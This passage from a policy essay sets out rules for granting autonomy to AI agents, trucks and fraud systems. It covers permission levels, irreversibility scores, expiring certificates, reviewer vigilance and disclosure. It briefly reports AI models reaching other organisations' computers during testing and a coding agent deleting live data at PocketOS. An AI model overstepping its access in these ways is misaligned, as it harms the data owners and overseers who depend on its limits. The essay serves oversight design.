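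Under other parts of the Act, however, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks from development as well as from sale and use. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a research model that the company never sells. The Act's preamble says they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether building the next commercial model counts as a purely internal process.

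OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's practices match the Act. OpenAI says its own policy sometimes goes beyond current legal requirements, and that the framework also follows the EU's voluntary code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law addresses staff use more directly by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Europe, older laws on computer crime and personal data may better protect the victims of an escaped test, because they apply whether or not the model is on sale.

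## What should a rule for granting autonomy contain?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their checks only after their models had reached other organisations' computers. A rule for granting autonomy should set such checks in advance. It should state what a system may do alone and under what operating conditions, what evidence is needed to move it to the next stage, and what ends the permission. Several recent proposals for AI agents cover parts of such a rule, and most of their ideas also apply to machines.

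### Permission below capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out a method for ExxonMobil, their employer, in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers rate each agent separately for capability and permission. The lowest capability rating is for a model that returns a result when called, and the highest is for a system that could run a whole operation.

The permission rating depends on what people still do. At the first level, a person starts every task. At the second, the agent only gives advice. At the third, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard. At the fourth, people set only goals and limits, and at the fifth, they set only policies.

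A system's capability determines the highest level of autonomy it may be granted. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company has to redesign the application.

ExxonMobil keeps two of its systems one autonomy level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this alone, but an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other only advises engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company can also move a system down a level without rating its capability again.

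The ceiling is less convincing than the separation. Labrador's crewless ore trains could not detect a person on the track, so they would rate near the bottom of this scale and need somebody to start every task. Zheng and colleagues concede that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, and that exception fits the trains better than their table does. They also leave the most important step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, to each company and its existing questionnaire.

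### Grading actions by how hard they are to undo

Two other proposals grade individual actions instead of whole systems. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which examines when an insurer could cover an agent's mistakes, gives each action an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent might do at a bank into twelve classes. Hsu formerly headed the American agency that supervises national banks.

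| Action | Score in Xu and colleagues | Grade in Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 | Nothing to reverse |
| Edit a file under version control | 0.10 | Reversible |
| Send a message outside the company | 0.80 | Hard to reverse |
| Make a payment | 0.90 | Irreversible |
| Delete something permanently | 1.00 | No class of its own |
| Create another agent or give it access | No score | Amplifies other risks |

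Xu and colleagues multiply the irreversibility score by a weighted average of four other factors: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task the action comes, and how clearly the logs would tie a loss to the agent. An action that scores 0 for irreversibility therefore gets a risk score of 0, whatever the other factors are.

In one worked example, an agent repairs some code and then converts a live database to a new format. Six of its ten actions only read files. The code edit gets a risk score of 0.08. The conversion scores 0.62, which is its irreversibility (0.90) multiplied by its average on the other factors (0.69). The estimated chance of failure rises from 6% to 23% at that step, so a monitor with a 15% limit would stop the agent before it overwrote any records.

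The method also directs human attention better than a list of dangerous tools does. Across 1,000 real runs by coding agents, checking every use of a dangerous tool required intervening in about 26% of runs, and the worst 5% of runs still lost about $5,000 on average. Intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced interventions to 19% of runs and that loss to about $3,100. The losses are estimated from the paper's own rules, not real insurance claims, so the comparison is better evidence for selective review than for the dollar amounts.

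A single scale can miss serious harms, though. Recording a fraud finding in an agency's database would score about 0.20 because the computer can easily restore the old entry, but that score leaves out the wages the state takes from the person in the meantime. Reading scores 0 even when the files are medical records, although Hsu and colleagues add a separate rating for sensitive data. Another advantage of their classes is that a bank must list what the agent may not do as well as what it may. They also point out that, judged by its actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

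### Permission that expires

Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank sign a claim that its agent works reliably under specified conditions: the amount of autonomy, the kind of work, the actions covered and the controls in place. The claim would lapse after a fixed period, one month in their examples, or when the bank makes a material change, such as adding a riskier action or removing a critical control. The proposal is still a working draft, and they have not yet tested whether two banks would describe the same agent in the same way.

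*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposed a similar scheme in 2025, run by an outside body. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent acts at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read. The certificate would need renewing if the agent got a new tool or working environment. Certificates would make permission easier to check, but the paper defines its levels by the user's role, so the issuer would still need a way to grade the harm a failure could cause.

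The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide how to act. It lists factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data and irreversible actions, and factors that make one more likely, such as complex tasks and exposure to untrusted websites. It recommends gradual rollout with monitoring, and human approval both for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

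IMDA revised the guidance in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version advises organisations to track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, but still lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate.

### Eight criteria

A complete rule needs eight criteria, four about how bad a failure could be and four about the evidence and safeguards. The worst credible harm comes first, because an average can hide it. Under the car safety standard ISO 26262, one likely death gets the same grade as fifty, so the rule should also count the people who could be harmed. It should include harm other than injury and be applied to the particular use instead of the field. For example, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) places scheduling in a tier of limited consequence, but IMDA points out that a wrong medical appointment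 can affect a patient's health.

A rule should consider both how many people are exposed and whether they consented, because it should allow less risk to people who never agreed to it. A permission that is acceptable among trained mine workers may therefore be unacceptable on a road, even with the same number of people within reach.

Being able to reverse a decision helps only if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose a program makes 100 decisions a day and gets five wrong. If someone notices after a week, 35 decisions need correcting, but after two years about 3,650 do. Syed and colleagues therefore judge severity partly by whether anyone could detect a failure before it does harm.

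A rule should limit how many copies of a system may run and require companies to release updates to a few copies at a time, because a common-cause failure can affect every copy at once. Xu and colleagues show for insurance that adding more copies doesn't spread this risk. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that a bad update makes every customer's agent fail, at $10,000 each, and that losses otherwise average $100 per customer. The expected loss is $199 per customer. If failures were independent, the average loss across thousands of customers would stay close to that amount each year. Because the agents fail together, the average has a standard deviation of about $985 however many customers there are.

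The human baseline keeps a rule from requiring perfection of a machine that would replace a dangerous human practice. It also keeps a company from claiming that its machine does better than people without measuring how people do in the same conditions.

Evidence from one stage must apply to the next, so a company can rely on the confidence horizon only for similar work with much the same software. The fallback, whether a person or a second set of brakes, must also work, and the company should test it by deliberately causing the failure it is meant to handle.

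Finally, the operator must report failures, and the rule must state in advance what will reduce or end the permission, because after an incident managers have a strong incentive to call it a special case. Utah's prescription pilot sets no scores for moving between phases, which makes it easier to advance to a later phase than to return to an earlier one.

An operator shouldn't add these criteria into one score, because strong evidence on one could hide a failure on another. Hsu and colleagues instead set minimums, so a critical failure blocks approval even when average performance is excellent.

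### A truck, a fraud system and a coding agent

Applied to three difficult cases, the criteria might give the following first permissions.

| | Highway freight truck | Benefits-fraud system | Coding agent with access to live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst credible harm** | Many deaths in one crash | Thousands of innocent people lose income | Permanent loss of data that others depend on |
| **People exposed** | Motorists, without their agreement | Claimants, who can't refuse | Customers, who may not know |
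| **Time to notice a failure** | Seconds | Months or years | Seconds to days |
| **Common cause** | Faulty update or sudden storm | One bad rule for every claim | One model update at many companies |
| **May do alone at first** | Drive one route in dry weather, in a small fleet | Compare records and draft questions | Edit and test a separate copy of the code |
| **Needs a person** | Restart after an unexplained stop | Any finding of fraud, penalty or seizure | Any change to a live system |
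| **Loses permission if** | It misses a hazard it should have detected | It accuses more innocent people than caseworkers do | It attempts a forbidden action |

For the truck, much of the rule's protection would come from a limit on fleet size. Suppose Aurora's 440,000 miles to June 2026 were free of mishaps and its engineers could defend 90% prior confidence. With a 5% limit on risk, that record would support about 1.3 million more miles. At the 550 miles per truck per day that Aurora's revenue forecast implies, 25 trucks would take about three months to drive that far, but 200 would take only 12 days, leaving the company hardly any time to learn from the first trucks. Aurora should also cut a brake circuit and block a sensor at highway speed on a closed track, to check that the truck can still reach the roadside.

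The fraud system needs a firmer limit on its actions. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read the records, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact the customer.

Under that rule, Michigan's program could have found mismatches in the records but not declared fraud. If a claimant didn't answer, the safe fallback would have been to collect nothing until a caseworker had reviewed the file. Regular sampling would also have taken little work. Since 93% of the unreviewed findings were wrong, a caseworker who checked 20 of them at random would have found 18 or 19 errors on average.

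The company should grant the coding agent autonomy for individual actions, because the same agent may edit a test file one minute and a customer database the next. Hsu and colleagues would let it read code, run tests and propose changes, but not merge its changes into the main version, release them or read secret keys. Supervision can't replace these limits, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. It is safer to give the agent no power to delete live data and to keep a backup that it can't reach. The company should test that backup by restoring its systems from it.

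### Where consequence and visibility disagree

Ranking by visibility would give autonomy to the coding agent first, then the fraud system, then the truck. Ranking by consequence gives a different order, because the fraud system reaches many people and its errors take a long time to notice.

A small truck pilot could reasonably come before an unsupervised fraud system. Ten trucks each driving 550 miles a day would cover about two million miles a year. Even if they were ten times as deadly as the average American vehicle, they would kill someone about once in five years. Michigan's fraud system made tens of thousands of false accusations in two years. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people will weigh a death against thousands of wrongful penalties differently, and one truck could hit a coach and kill many people. But a company that considered only public visibility would never make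 the comparison.

Ranking by consequence of failure distinguishes a coding agent working on a disposable copy from one working on a hospital's live records, while ranking by visibility treats them alike because the public sees neither. Ranking by visibility would also hold back a slow pavement robot, which is conspicuous but seldom dangerous, without making anyone much safer.

### The cost of waiting

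A cautious rule can lead to more deaths if the people the machine would replace do worse than it would. The best-known estimate of these deaths is in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017), which compares allowing the sale of driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term in any scenario, and in some it led to over half a million more. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, earlier use could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

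A 10% safety advantage alone can't account for savings that large. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts annual US road deaths at 35,200. If every car had become driverless overnight and stayed 10% safer, about 3,500 lives would have been saved a year, or some 106,000 over 30 years. Most of the larger savings must come from driverless cars spreading and improving during years when a stricter policy would have kept them off the road. The argument therefore supports an early, limited start only if the company records and corrects its errors.

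It also assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer, which Koopman and Wagner doubt a company can prove before deployment. The arithmetic supports their doubt. Over 25 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 270 people, and cars that are 10% safer would kill about 243. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 16 in either direction, so even after 25 billion miles, the safer cars would have only a 50% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. Injuries are far more common, so the same test based on them would take about 350 million miles, which a large fleet could drive.

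The average driver is also a debatable baseline, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A self-driving car 10% safer than that average may be more dangerous than the sober passenger who would otherwise have driven.

The harm caused by delay is still a good reason to keep evidence requirements proportionate and to let a company start where it can gather that evidence with few people exposed. This reason is weaker outside transport. A benefits agency that keeps its caseworkers for another year instead of automating fraud accusations loses some money to fraud, but the delay causes hardly any deaths.

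### Half-supervised stages

When staging removes human supervision gradually, the middle stages may be the most dangerous. In *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), a paper from the US research non-profit MITRE, LaCelle warns that cars which rely on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones. Drivers need time to understand a situation before they can take over, and most have no training with the automation. LaCelle concludes that staged deployment with people in the loop may not be feasible.

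A more accurate agent can do more harm if its reviewer becomes less attentive. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's proposals is wrong, and a reviewer who expects mistakes catches 90% of them, so one proposal in 1,000 does harm. The developer then improves the agent until only one proposal in 500 is wrong, but the reviewer gets bored and catches only 20% of the mistakes. Now one proposal in 625 does harm.

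Reviewers may approve everything by reflex, which is a serious objection to counting a person as a safeguard merely because one is present. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how its reviewers behave, so an agent whose logs show reflexive approval would count as more autonomous than its settings imply. They also suggest measuring how many errors a reviewer catches by planting wrong but harmless proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. If a reviewer caught all 29 of 29 planted proposals, that would show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90%. Reviewers would need protection from punishment over the results, or they might learn to spot the tests instead of the errors.

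Staging can still work despite this objection, because a company can narrow operating conditions instead of adding a passive supervisor. Kodiak ran trucks with empty cabs on slow oilfield roads before trying it on an interstate. Hsu and colleagues likewise think an agent that acts alone within strict limits, with a tested way to stop safely, may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. But this works only where the agent can stop safely. A truck can pull over, while an agent that has sent half of a batch of payments may cause problems whether it stops or continues.

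### Operators who grade themselves

The operator usually knows the system best and gains most from a lenient grade. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and label each claim by whether the bank merely asserted it, tested it itself, or had an independent assessor test it. A claim's overall label is the lowest that any part of it earns, so a claim with an untested fallback gets the lowest label even if an independent assessor has tested the agent's actions. If the bank can't say what the agent can do or what limits it, it has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

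Testing would also catch honest mistakes. At PocketOS, a test of the agent's access token would have shown that it could delete live data, while a review of the company's written policy might not have.

Hsu and colleagues haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a developer that pays for its own certificate can look for a lenient issuer. Insurers have a better incentive to grade accurately, because they lose money when a grade is wrong. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a flat premium overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000, so an insurer has good reason to look closely at each use. But insurance covers only losses that somebody can claim, and someone falsely accused by a government program isn't the insurer's customer.

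The safest arrangement is probably for a regulator to choose the assessor for high-consequence uses and check a random sample of the lower-risk claims. This would cost money and delay some harmless systems, so the regulator could accept self-testing wherever the worst credible harm is small and quickly reversible.

### Disclosure

The rule shouldn't use public visibility to decide which system gets autonomy first, but it should make up for low visibility by requiring disclosure. Operators of systems that the public seldom sees, such as fraud-detection programs and mine trucks, should publish more than robotaxi companies do. At a minimum, they should publish what the system may do alone, how many hours, trips or decisions it has completed, its serious failures and any change to its permissions.

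The people exposed need information about their own cases, which a public report doesn't provide. A claimant should learn that a program flagged the case, which records it compared, and how to reach a person who can overrule the program. Michigan's unread notices are a reason to require agencies to confirm delivery before imposing a penalty. An operator can reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, such as how a coding agent stores its access keys.

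Full publicity could discourage honest reporting, as Cruise's account of its crash suggests. LaCelle recommends that car makers pool their safety data through a trusted third party that removes company names, because the threat of punishment stifles reports. But participation would be voluntary, so the companies with most to hide could stay out. A better rule would require companies to report near misses confidentially and would make serious failures and operating totals public. The regulator would still need company names to tell which operator should lose its permission.
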